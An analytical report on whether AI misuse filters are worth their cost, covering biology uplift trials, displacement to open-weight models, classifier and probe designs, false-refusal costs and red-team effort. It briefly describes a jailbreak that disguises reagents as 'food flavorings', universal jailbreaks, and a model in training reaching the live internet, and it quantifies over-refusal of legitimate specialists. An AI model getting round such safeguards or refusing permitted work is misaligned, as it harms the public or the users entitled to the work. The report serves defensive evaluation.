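*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which has Righetti among its senior authors, tested whether LLMs help novices carry out experiments, rather than just answer questions about them. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without LLMs. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

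Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models made no visible difference to how many people completed them.

The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval puts the LLM group's success rate between about a quarter of the internet group's rate and 2.6 times it. At the top end, about 17% of the LLM group would succeed, roughly ten percentage points more than without AI. That is as large as the increase Righetti uses as his laboratory threshold, so the results make an effect of that size unlikely but don't quite exclude it. The trial's tasks were also not identical to his, which end in a working influenza virus.

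The trial showed signs of a smaller benefit. The LLM group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 69% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that LLMs made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times.

Suppose the same ratios applied to an attacker's whole chance of success in the worked example, which starts at 1% without AI:

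| Success with AI, relative to without | Damage per harmful exchange | Net benefit of the filter per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 times | none | −$150,000 |
| 1.17 times | $167 | $0 |
| 1.42 times | $420 | $228,000 |
| 2 times (the example) | $1,000 | $750,000 |
| 2.62 times | $1,620 | $1,308,000 |

The filter pays for itself if it brings an improvement of at least about 17%. The estimate of 1.42 is well above that, but the range around it includes values at which the filter would cost more than it saves.

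Studies of written and computer-based tasks tend to give more alarming results than laboratory studies. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems of this kind, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. Nearly 90% reported little trouble getting sensitive information out of the models despite their safeguards. Using 4.16 in the table above would imply $3,160 of damage per exchange, more than seven times the laboratory figure.

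The difference in tasks explains the gap, not newer AI, since both groups of novices used models from about the same period. A correct answer is only part of a successful experiment. A person still has to recognise that it is correct, find the right materials and carry out the procedure without contaminating anything. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, which suggests that people lose some of the benefit before any lab work begins. A developer who treats a benchmark score as a measure of uplift will probably overestimate the harm.

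Access to AI doesn't always improve performance on written tasks, though. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes an earlier RAND study in which 45 participants planned a biological attack. The study used much older models, and the groups with an LLM did not score significantly higher than those with only the internet.

### What the forecasters learned

The laboratory result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, taken before they knew the results. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would succeed with the internet and 27% with LLMs. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters were closest, at 8% and 16%.

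After seeing the results, 65 of the 77 panelists answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Even 0.3% is well below the 1.5% that an earlier panel had forecast if AI matched the virologists, which o3 had already done when this panel first answered. The panels and the exact definitions differed, but the later panel clearly did not think the risk had already increased fivefold.

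Parry and colleagues also asked what result from a future trial would change the forecasts. If 25% of novices succeeded with LLMs and 5% without, the median risk would be 0.7%. A fivefold increase in novices' success rate in the laboratory would roughly double the risk of an outbreak, because an attacker still has to want a catastrophe, choose a virus that spreads and avoid the police. Righetti's increase is larger, at sevenfold, partly because his scenario adds help with planning and assumes that more people would try.

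The trial tested models from the summer of 2025, which are several generations old by late 2026. How far its results apply to current models depends on why the novices failed. A model that gives better advice would help only a little if the main obstacle was manual skill, but if the main obstacle was bad advice, it may already be disappearing.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND (2026) suggest that bad advice was at least part of the reason. They reanalysed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often been wrong. Newer models gave more accurate advice. This removes the best argument for applying the 5.2% figure unchanged to newer models, but it doesn't establish that a novice with a 2026 model would succeed, because the reanalysis included no new lab work.

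Before the reanalysis appeared, the forecasters expected a repeat of the trial to find 7% succeeding with LLMs in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These forecasts could be too high or too low, since forecasters had underestimated how fast AI would pass the virology test and overestimated how much it would help in the lab. Until somebody repeats the trial, a developer can use 1.4 times as a starting point for older models and should test a wide range above it for newer ones.

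### Harm that moves elsewhere

Even a correct estimate of uplift overstates the benefit of a filter if blocked users switch to other models. The problem is greatest with open-weight models, because anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own computer without the filters the developer put around it.

Suppose the assistant in the example will be in service for 12 months. After four months, somebody releases an equally capable open-weight model with no filter, and half of the misusers switch to it. The filter has its full benefit for the first four months and half of it for the other eight, so over the year it keeps (4 + 8 × ½) / 12, or two-thirds, of its benefit. The harm avoided falls from $10.8 million to $7.2 million. The filter still costs $1.8 million to run, so its net benefit falls from $9 million to $5.4 million.

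In general, if the deployment lasts T months, the substitute arrives after L months and a share s of the harm then moves to it, the remaining benefit is:

Share remaining = 1 − s·(1 − L/T)

For the 12-month deployment, this gives:

| Months until a substitute | Share remaining if half the harm moves | Net benefit | Share remaining if all of it moves | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $3.6 million | 0% | −$1.8 million |
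| 4 | 67% | $5.4 million | 33% | $1.8 million |
| 8 | 83% | $7.2 million | 67% | $5.4 million |
| 12 | 100% | $9.0 million | 100% | $9.0 million |

If everybody switches, the filter needs a lead of two months to cover its cost.

The share s should measure harm rather than the number of misusers. Determined people with technical skills are the most likely to find another model and to succeed in misusing it. If half of the misusers switch, and that half accounts for 90% of the expected damage, only 40% of the benefit remains.

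The four months, like the rest of the example, are invented, and a real estimate has to measure the lead in the ability that matters. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that one model may be an adequate substitute for another at finding software vulnerabilities but not at breaking into a network on its own. An average gap across general benchmarks, or one measured only on cybersecurity tasks, could therefore be badly wrong for biology. For laboratory advice, a developer could note when a closed model first matched the virologists, as o3 had by April 2025, and how much later an open-weight model did the same. The lead runs from when the ability first becomes available, so an assistant that launches three months later has three months less of it.

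Displacement also affects the people a developer wants to help. Commey compares how long skilled attackers and ordinary defenders need to find a substitute for a restricted model. With his illustrative values, attackers take 1.05 years on average and defenders take 1.43 years. If attackers do find a substitute first, they have the capability for a period when many defenders do not. A filter for cyberattacks can have the same effect if it blocks a small company's security staff while professional criminals move to another model. Such a refusal costs much more than the ten cents in the example.

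### Safeguards that users can remove

Developers of open-weight models face this problem in its extreme form, because a skilled user can strip out the safeguards on the day of release. It is tempting to conclude that the safeguards are worthless. Commey shows when they are not, using a model of social welfare that distinguishes skilled attackers, casual misusers and defenders. With slightly simplified symbols, removable safeguards are worth having if:

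(δ·m − β·k·d − a) / ρ + i > 0

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | share of casual misuse that the safeguards deter | 0.62 |
| m | yearly damage from casual misuse without them | 0.62 |
| β | damage prevented by one unit of defensive capability | 1 |
| k | share of defensive work lost to the safeguards' friction | 0.13 |
| d | defensive capability that the model provides | 1.50 |
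| a | other yearly benefits lost because of the safeguards | 0.06 |
| ρ | yearly discount rate | 0.35 |
| i | additional permanent loss if the model has no safeguards | 0.14 |

The condition doesn't include skilled attackers, because they remove the safeguards and do the same damage either way. The decision therefore depends on whether deterring casual misusers is worth the inconvenience to everyone else.

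The values are in arbitrary units and come from Commey's baseline, except for β, which he gives no value for and which is set to 1 here for convenience. The safeguards then prevent 0.38 of casual misuse a year but lose 0.20 through weaker defence and 0.06 in other benefits, which leaves 0.13. Dividing that by the discount rate gives a lasting value of 0.37, and adding the permanent loss avoided brings the total to 0.51. The safeguards are therefore worth having, and would remain so as long as they deterred at least a third of casual misuse. They would not be worth having if a unit of defence prevented about twice as much damage.

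δ may shrink over time, because once a skilled user has posted a copy of the model without its safeguards, casual misusers can download it without any skill. Commey's condition treats deterrence as constant, so it probably overstates the benefit of safeguards on popular models, for which such copies are easy to find.

The wider model also compares open release with keeping the weights private and with giving defenders a head start. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% and private weights in 18.3%. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges chosen for the inputs. When Commey widened the ranges, the share for private weights rose to 32.3%, and when he narrowed them, it fell to 7.7%. The conditions under which each policy comes out best are therefore more useful than its score.

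### Frequent, smaller harms

Estimates for fraud and self-harm need the same four quantities, but the values are very different. Suppose a swindler asks the assistant to write a message and sends it to 1,000 people. One recipient in 20,000 would pay if the swindler had written the message, and one in 10,000 pays when the assistant writes it. Each victim loses $1,000. On average, the assistant adds 0.05 victims and $50 in losses per exchange.

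This is less than the example filter's break-even point of $167, but attempts at fraud may be much more common than attempts at mass murder. If one exchange in 100,000 is an attempt at fraud, the filter stops 9,000 of them a month and prevents losses of $450,000, for a net benefit of $300,000. It breaks even at about one exchange in 300,000.

A developer can also check such an estimate against events. The assistant would add 500 victims a month, enough to study with police reports, bank records or an experiment in which volunteers receive harmless imitations of both messages. A developer can't check an estimate for engineered epidemics this way, because it can't wait for enough of them to happen.

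Displacement is probably worse for fraud, however, because writing a persuasive message takes far less ability than guiding someone through an experiment. A small open-weight model may already be good enough, in which case the lead is zero. If more than two-thirds of the fraud moved elsewhere, the filter in this example would lose money.

Money lost is the natural measure of harm from fraud, but it leaves out distress and the hours victims spend on the phone with their bank. It also gives $1,000 stolen from a pensioner the same weight as $1,000 stolen from a large company. Analysts usually count the whole loss, even though the thief now has the money, because they see no reason to count the proceeds of a crime as a benefit to society.

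Estimating the damage from self-harm requires a value for health and life. At Righetti's value per death, a bad answer that raises a user's chance of suicide by one in 10,000 causes $875 in expected damage from deaths, and one that raises it by one in a million causes $8.75. No ethical trial could show which increase is closer to the truth, because researchers can't give dangerous answers to people in distress. Such people's risk of suicide is also well above zero without the assistant, so a death that follows a bad answer doesn't prove that the answer caused it.

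For injuries that people survive, analysts often use health-adjusted years, which count a year in full health as one and a year with pain or disability as less. To convert these to dollars, suppose the $8.75 million represents 40 remaining years of healthy life, or about $219,000 a year. Preventing an injury in which someone loses the equivalent of a fifth of a healthy year is then worth about $44,000.

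The choice of unit also changes the value of preventing a death. A statistical life is valued at $8.75 million at any age. With health-adjusted years, preventing a death is worth $13.1 million for a 20-year-old with 60 years left and $2.2 million for a 75-year-old with ten years left. A developer of a service for teenagers would therefore find safeguards against self-harm more valuable using health-adjusted years, even with the same evidence about the safeguards.

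For self-harm, ten cents is far too low an estimate of the cost of a false refusal, because a person who mentions suicide and gets only a refusal may lose a conversation that would have helped. A filter that replaces the answer with a good one, or passes the conversation to a trained person, may do much better than one that blocks the answer.

Most filters cover several kinds of harm, and an average across them can hide a failure to catch the most damaging kind. Suppose that of the 1,000 harmful exchanges in the example, 990 are fraud attempts that would each cause $50 of damage. For the overall average to be $1,000, the other ten must average about $95,000 each. A filter that caught 900 of the fraud attempts and missed all ten of the others would have a recall of 90%, but it would prevent only $45,000 of harm a month at a cost of $150,000.

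## What a content filter costs

The worked example uses a cheap, recent filter that would cost $150,000 a month. A filter like the one Anthropic described in January 2025 would cost about $2.75 million a month on the same traffic, roughly three times the value of the harm it prevents.

### What to count

The example counts only compute and false refusals. A complete budget has six items:

| Cost | How to measure it |
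|---|---|
| Compute | Tokens the filter processes, times the price per token, on a sample of real traffic |
| Delay | Time to the first and last word of an answer, with the filter on and off |
| False refusals | Harmless exchanges in a labelled sample of blocked ones, times the cost of each |
| Human review | Flags that go to reviewers, times minutes per flag, times wages |
| Appeals | Complaints, times minutes per complaint, times wages |
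| Building and retraining | Salaries, labelled data and training compute, spread over the months until the next rebuild |

Reviewers can cost more than the filter. If each flag takes a minute to review and reviewers cost $30 an hour, review in the example costs $250,000 a month, which cuts the net benefit from $750,000 to $500,000. If the filter flagged 0.38% of traffic, review would cost $1.9 million a month.

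Somebody also has to be on duty at all hours to review urgent alerts. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes an incident in September 2026 in which a model in training reached the live internet. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, which costs $22,000 a month at the same wage, however few alerts arrive.

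Appeals are cheaper. If one in 100 false refusals leads to a complaint and each complaint takes five minutes to handle, the developer in the example pays for about 420 hours a month, or $12,500. Successful appeals also give the developer labelled false positives, though only from users who complained.

The cost of building a filter hardly depends on traffic, so it matters most to small developers. The filter in the example gains 0.075 cents per exchange before fixed costs. If building and retraining cost $600,000 a year, the service needs about 67 million exchanges a month to cover them. François and colleagues report that developers who use open models face extra work in building filters, because safety tools lack common standards and often don't work together. Most closed models that developers reach through an API already include some filtering.

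A new model can also require another round of tuning. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries after their resistance to jailbreaks (ways around safeguards) had worsened.

### Delay

The delay from a filter costs the developer little, but it affects every user. A tenth of a second on each of the 1 billion exchanges adds up to about 28,000 hours a month, or $556,000 if an hour of a user's time is worth $20. This probably overstates the loss, because few people would notice a tenth of a second, though they would notice a full second.

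Good design can avoid most of the delay. A small separate classifier can check a prompt while the main model works on it. A probe, which is a very small classifier that reads activations the main model has already computed, adds almost no delay. In an end-to-end test in *NeuroFilter* (2026), an agent took 6.031 seconds without a filter and practically the same time with one of this kind. Unlike a separate classifier, a probe can't block a prompt before the main model has processed it, but this wastes very little computation when nearly all requests are harmless.

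Asking another language model to judge each exchange slows a chatbot down. In *Preventing Another Tessa* (2025), a small study of safeguards for health chatbots, a judge that checked finished answers multiplied the running time by 1.2 and the number of tokens by 2.1. It blocked all 50 malicious test prompts. A version in which the chatbot returned its answer and a safety verdict in a single call also blocked all 50, at close to the original cost. But with no misses in 50 attempts, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%, so the test can't show that the cheaper version is equally reliable.

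Checking the complete answer before showing it would also make users wait. Anthropic's first output classifier instead scored the answer token by token and cut it off when the score got too high. Users could read the answer as it was generated, but in 1.17% of test attacks they would have seen harmful information before the classifier cut it off.

### Working out the compute

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the compute cost of its filter from token counts (a token is a word or part of a word) and prices. In 1,000 random exchanges from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, the average input had 19,323 tokens and the average answer 607. Inputs can be this long because they include the earlier conversation and any attached documents.

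The filter had two parts, both based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a cheaper model than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet they protected. An input classifier processed the 19,323 tokens of input, and an output classifier processed the 607 tokens of the answer. The classifiers wrote almost nothing themselves, so their cost was nearly all for reading:

Overhead = (I + O)·q / (I·p_in + O·p_out)

I and O are the numbers of input and output tokens, q is the classifier's price per input token, and p_in and p_out are the main model's prices per input and output token. In early 2025 Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Sonnet, and $0.80 per million input tokens for Haiku. At those prices the answer costs 6.7 cents and the filter adds 1.6 cents, an overhead of 23.8%. This matches the published 23.7% apart from rounding.

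About 97% of the filter's cost comes from checking inputs, because they are 32 times as long as the answers. The overhead therefore depends heavily on what people use the assistant for. With 500 tokens in and 500 out, the same two classifiers would add only 9%. A developer should put its own token counts into the formula instead of using the 23.7% figure.

The size of the classifier matters just as much. If Anthropic had used Sonnet to check Sonnet, the overhead would have been about 89%. Having the classifiers write out their reasoning first would have doubled the cost of the service.

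Prices are an imperfect measure of compute because they include a profit margin, which may differ between models. A developer who knows the size of both models can count operations instead. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) uses the approximation that a model performs two operations per parameter for each token. A 4-billion-parameter classifier then needs 8 billion operations per token and a 27-billion-parameter main model needs 54 billion, so the classifier adds about 15% to the main model's compute.

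### Four designs

Anthropic's first design, with separate input and output classifiers, increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points when it filtered only for chemical weapons. A version that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had a false positive rate of about 1.74%, which in the example would mean $1.74 million a month in false refusals instead of $380,000. An early prototype, tuned to stop as much as possible, refused 44% of traffic, which would cost $44 million a month at ten cents per refusal.

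Separate input and output classifiers can also miss attacks that disguise the answer. For example, an attacker can tell the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the answer looks harmless on its own. Anthropic therefore replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request. In red-teaming, this more than halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities per attempt, but it cost about 50% more because a Haiku-sized model now had to check the answers as well as the requests.

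A cascade brought the cost down. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the cost as:

Total cost = cost of first stage + share escalated × cost of second stage

In Anthropic's cascade, the first stage cost about a third as much per exchange as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore cost 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the larger second-stage classifier on everything, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that. The whole system was 5.4 times cheaper than the exchange classifier, but only part of that saving came from the cascade, because the newer second-stage classifier was already three times cheaper by itself.

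The next step was to replace the small classifier with a probe. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculate that this takes about 377,000 operations per token for a model with 27 billion parameters, less than 1/20,000 of what a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters uses. In training they average the score over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word is less likely to cause a refusal.

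The first stage is nearly free, so almost all of the cost comes from the 5.5% of traffic that the probe escalates. The cascade formula gives a cost of 0.055 instead of 0.43, a reduction of about eight times, which matches the published figure. The cost is more than 40 times lower than that of the exchange classifier. For escalated exchanges, the system combines the scores of the probe and the larger classifier, which works better than using either score alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

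OpenAI has moved in the same direction. It says that it added activation classifiers to its safeguards against cyber abuse for GPT-5.6.

### The same traffic with each design

With the worked example's traffic and running cost, and 90% recall for every design, the results are:

| Design | Added compute | Refusal rate | Cost per month | Break-even damage per harmful exchange | Net benefit per month |
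|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 23.7% | 0.38% | $2,750,000 | $3,060 | −$1,850,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 36% | 0.038% | $3,590,000 | $3,990 | −$2,690,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 6.6% | 0.036% | $695,000 | $770 | $205,000 |
| Probe plus classifier | 1% | 0.05% | $150,000 | $167 | $750,000 |

At $1,000 of damage per harmful exchange, the first two designs cost more than the damage they prevent, while the last two cost less. Someone who was right to reject filters as too expensive in early 2025 could have been wrong to do so a year later, even if their estimate of the danger hadn't changed.

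The compute figures for the exchange classifier and the cascade are approximate. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues publish only relative compute figures, and the table applies those to the original 23.7%, although their baseline system had a smaller output classifier than the original.

The fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% is partly due to a change in what was measured. The 0.38% is the increase over the unprotected model in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations, and Anthropic notes that it was not statistically significant. The 0.05% is the share of all traffic that the newer system flagged in a month-long trial. When Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared the designs on production traffic, the older one refused 0.073%. On that comparison, refusals fell by about a third, and the probe design refused slightly more than the two designs before it. Using 0.073% in the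 first row would lower the monthly cost to $2.44 million, but the old design would still lose money because of its compute.

A flag rate counts correct flags as well as false ones. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, while the paper calls it the share of queries refused. The difference between the two rates is negligible at the example's base rate, but it grows where harmful use is more common.

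The 1% overhead may not apply to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in the month-long trial. Anthropic gives that figure for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, which had five times the list price. If the filter costs the same in dollars on both models, its overhead on Sonnet 4.5 would be about 5%. That would raise the total cost in the example to $550,000 and leave a net benefit of $350,000.

These figures all come from the developer, and outsiders can't check them against a computing bill. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, also at Anthropic, say they can't report their methods' true costs for commercial reasons, so they use illustrative values. They estimate that a probe adds about 0.1% to compute and performs about as well as a separate classifier that adds 2%. Retraining only the last layer of the main model as a classifier adds 4.25% in their illustration and performs slightly better than a separate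 classifier that adds 25%. None of these methods had faced attackers trying to defeat them specifically.

### Google DeepMind's probes

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), working at another company, found similar savings in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks and built a cascade that passed a prompt to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash when a probe was uncertain. Deferring about 8% of prompts gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide.

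The paper also reports that a cascade can outperform Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. But sending 8% of prompts to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them, if those prompts were of average length. The 8% and one-fiftieth figures therefore probably come from different settings, or the deferred prompts were shorter than average.

Long prompts caused the most trouble. The researchers hid attacks in prompts that were mostly computer code, often around 900,000 tokens long. A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of them, because a few dangerous sentences barely move the average. Taking the highest score instead can cause false alarms, because a very long prompt offers many chances for one. One probe of this type missed none of the hidden attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

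The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for further tests averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3% of the hidden attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts, though it was trained only on short prompts. A different probe trained on long prompts did slightly better on both measures but cost 22 times as much to train.

To set thresholds, the researchers gave false alarms on ordinary prompts a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5 and false alarms on harmless security questions a weight of 2. A rise of one percentage point in false alarms on ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as a rise of ten points in missed attacks. In the worked example, one point more false refusals costs $1 million a month and one point less recall costs $10,000, a ratio of 100 to 1. The ratio would be 10 to 1 if each harmful exchange did $10,000 of damage.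 Developers make this kind of judgement whenever they choose a threshold, even if they don't write it down.

### Savings that cost recall

A cascade can't catch a harmful exchange that its first stage lets through. If the first stage escalates 95% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 90%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that attackers may also find the first stage easier to evade than the stronger classifier in the second.

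In the example, whether the saving is worth it depends on how much damage each harmful exchange does. If running the larger classifier on 5.5% of traffic adds 1% to compute, running it on all traffic would add about 18%, or $1.8 million a month. Suppose that would raise recall from 90% to 95% with no additional false refusals. The cascade then saves $1.7 million a month but lets through 50 more harmful exchanges. If each does $1,000 of damage, the total is $50,000, so the cascade is clearly better. If each does more than about $34,000, running the larger classifier on all traffic is better.

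Fraud will rarely reach that level, but help with biological weapons might. A developer can therefore use the cheap cascade for most traffic and send everything on the most dangerous topics to the larger classifier. According to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, OpenAI has used a fast topic classifier to identify content related to biology before applying a more expensive check.

### What a false refusal costs

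The ten cents in the example is roughly the value of 18 seconds of a user's time at $20 an hour, about long enough to rephrase a question. But if a filter stops an AI agent halfway through a programming job, the user might lose $20, or 200 times as much, from $5 of compute and 15 minutes of work worth $15.

Lost customers add to the average cost of a false refusal. Suppose one false refusal in 1,000 makes a user cancel a $20 monthly subscription that would have lasted another year, and half of the revenue is profit. That adds 12 cents to the average, more than doubling it. A regulator would count a smaller loss, because a customer who moves to an equally good rival still gets the benefit of an assistant.

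For low-risk categories such as spam, a developer can measure cancellations by letting a random half of the flagged exchanges through and comparing how many users leave in each group. Asking users what they lost because of a refusal is easier, but the angriest users are the most likely to answer.

False refusals also fall mainly on people whose legitimate work resembles misuse, such as chemists, biologists and security researchers, so the average understates the effect on them. Sharma and colleagues tested their filter on 1,000 harmless chemistry questions from ordinary users. The model refused 3.6% by itself, and the filter blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase on general traffic. On a set of very difficult chemistry questions, the false positive rate was 26%, compared with 1.5% on an easier set. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes while catching the same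 share of attacks, so a developer can reduce false refusals by using more compute.

The probes for Gemini show a similar pattern. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions. They gave errors on such questions a low weight, which may be reasonable for Google's traffic as a whole, but a company that sells an assistant to security teams should give them a much higher one.

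Suppose such specialists send 1% of the traffic in the example but receive half of the 500,000 false refusals. Their false positive rate is then 2.5%, and a specialist with 50 exchanges a month gets more than one false refusal a month. Other users who use it as much get one about every six or seven years. If one in ten of the specialists' false refusals wastes half an hour of work worth $60 an hour, they lose $750,000 a month. That wipes out the filter's net benefit, even though the overall false positive rate is only 0.05%.

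Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said that the safeguards on its Astra model may "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*. The article doesn't give a rate. A buyer who depends on the model for security work would need the rate for its own tasks, since an average over all users would be a poor estimate of it.

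A developer can also make each refusal less costly by answering flagged requests with a weaker model, or by letting specialists prove who they are and then applying a higher threshold to them. If the weaker model's answer satisfied 70% of wrongly flagged users, the average cost of a false refusal in the example would fall from ten cents to three.

### Monitoring agents

Costs rise again when the system being checked is an agent that uses tools and works for hours. Whenever external users run GPT-6 Astra with tools, OpenAI monitors for signs that the model itself is misbehaving. OpenAI says only that this comes "with significant compute cost". *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the compute of the activity it covers, though the figure depends heavily on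 the workload.

In the worked example, a 20% overhead would be $2 million a month, 20 times the compute cost of the probe design. OpenAI's system also starts with cheap probes, but its later stages are much more expensive than a single classifier. Business Today describes reviewer models that examine the agent's reasoning and tool use, followed by investigative agents that can go through the full transcript. If reviewing a run costs as much as the run, escalating a fifth of all runs would produce a 20% overhead.

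This monitoring and a misuse filter prevent different harms, so a developer can't choose between them just by comparing 20% with 1%. But both draw on the same supply of computing power, and a developer whose assistant needs both has to pay for both.

Safeguards can also delay a product. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's new requirements, which include safety cases and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training, slow model releases. If a new model would earn $50 million a month in profit until its successor replaces it, a one-month delay costs the developer as much as running the example's cheap filter for nearly 28 years.

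## How much a filter stops once people adapt

In the worked example, the filter catches 90% of harmful exchanges, and the 1,000 harmful exchanges a month come from 100 users who try ten times each. If every try has a 10% chance of getting past the filter, 65 of those users get at least one harmful answer, so the filter fully stops only 35% of them.

The percentage to use in the formula depends on how many answers a misuser needs. If one answer is enough to do harm, the filter prevents about $350,000 of harm a month instead of $900,000, and its net benefit falls from $750,000 to $200,000. If a misuser needs ten different answers, almost nobody gets them all in ten tries, but people can keep trying. Each answer takes ten tries on average, so all ten take about 100 tries, or less than two hours at a minute per try.

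### Recall on a test set

Anthropic tested its first filter on 10,000 synthetic attacks, and the share that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%. Sharma and colleagues express the result as refusals: the protected model refused over 95% of the attacks, compared with 14% without the filter. If tries were independent, a person who made 50 of them at a success rate of 4.4% would succeed at least once 89% of the time:

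1 − (1 − 0.044)^50 = 0.89

Real tries aren't independent. Suppose half of all misusers never get through and the other half succeed on 8.8% of their tries. The average is still 4.4%, but only about 50% of people succeed within 50 tries. A test set can't distinguish this case from the previous one because it scores each request separately.

A filter stops fewer attacks when people can see which attempts failed and change the next one. Test sets don't measure this effect because their attacks stay the same. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested their best probe on about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier red-teaming, and about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. But the people who wrote those attacks had never faced the probe, so they could not look for its particular weaknesses.

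Recall is least useful for estimating how well a filter stops someone who has a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a system's safeguards for most harmful requests in a domain. Finding one may take a long time, but each further answer then takes almost no effort. Two filters could both stop 95% of a test set even though one takes ten minutes to defeat and the other takes 100 hours.

Account bans can make a mediocre filter much more effective. Suppose the filter flags every failed try, and the developer closes an account at its third flag. If 4.4% of tries succeed, an account has only a 13% chance of yielding a harmful answer before it closes, so a misuser needs about eight accounts on average to get one answer. If opening an account requires proof of identity, getting the accounts may take much longer than writing the requests.

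Recall is therefore a less useful measure than the effort each person needs to get the answers they want and the number of people who would give up before getting them.

### From hours of effort to yearly risk

Clymer and colleagues propose a way to convert this effort into an estimate of risk. It starts with a set of harmful requests representing what a misuser would have to ask. Each member of a red team tries to get useful answers to as many as possible. A grader scores every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model), and the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent. If a person's curve stays flat for weeks and then rises sharply, they have probably found a universal jailbreak. A slow, steady rise means that each request needs new work.

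The hours are of little use unless the red team tries as hard as a real misuser would. Clymer and colleagues would pay contractors a bonus for the risk they demonstrate, pay members of the public only for successes, and exclude anyone who owns shares in the developer. Red-teamers would keep their accounts so that they can spend their hours testing the filter. Each ban they would have received would add to their recorded time, based on a separate team's measurement of how long a banned user needs to get a new account.

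The red team's results are one of seven inputs:

| Symbol | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A | attempts per year | expert judgement |
| D | damage from one success | expert judgement |
| g(t) | how the time people will invest varies from person to person | expert judgement |
| p_none(t) | chance of success after t days without the assistant | expert judgement |
| p_pre(t) | chance of success after t days with the unprotected assistant | experts, using tests of the model's abilities |
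| Q | requests a novice makes per day to the unprotected assistant | experts, using tests of the model's abilities |
| E(r) | extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards | red team |

For any version of the assistant, the yearly risk is attempts times damage times the average chance of success:

Risk = A·D·∫₀^∞ p(t)·g(t) dt

The integral averages over people with different amounts of patience. Those who would keep going for a year contribute far more to it than those who would quit after two weeks.

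Safeguards delay success in this model:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Suppose a novice needs answers to 200 requests and makes ten a day. With an unprotected assistant, this takes 20 days. If getting the requests past safeguards adds 15 days, it takes 35. The curve of success against time shifts to the right, and more people give up before they succeed.

The assistant's uplift is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with no assistant. The paper's second equation, which gives the risk with no assistant, contains p_pre where the authors clearly mean p_none. A developer who copied it as printed would subtract the risk with the unprotected assistant and get an uplift of zero or less, however weak the safeguards were.

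More people can look for weaknesses once an assistant is public, so Clymer and colleagues would keep the red team working as long as the assistant is in service and update the estimate with each new result.

### What a delay is worth

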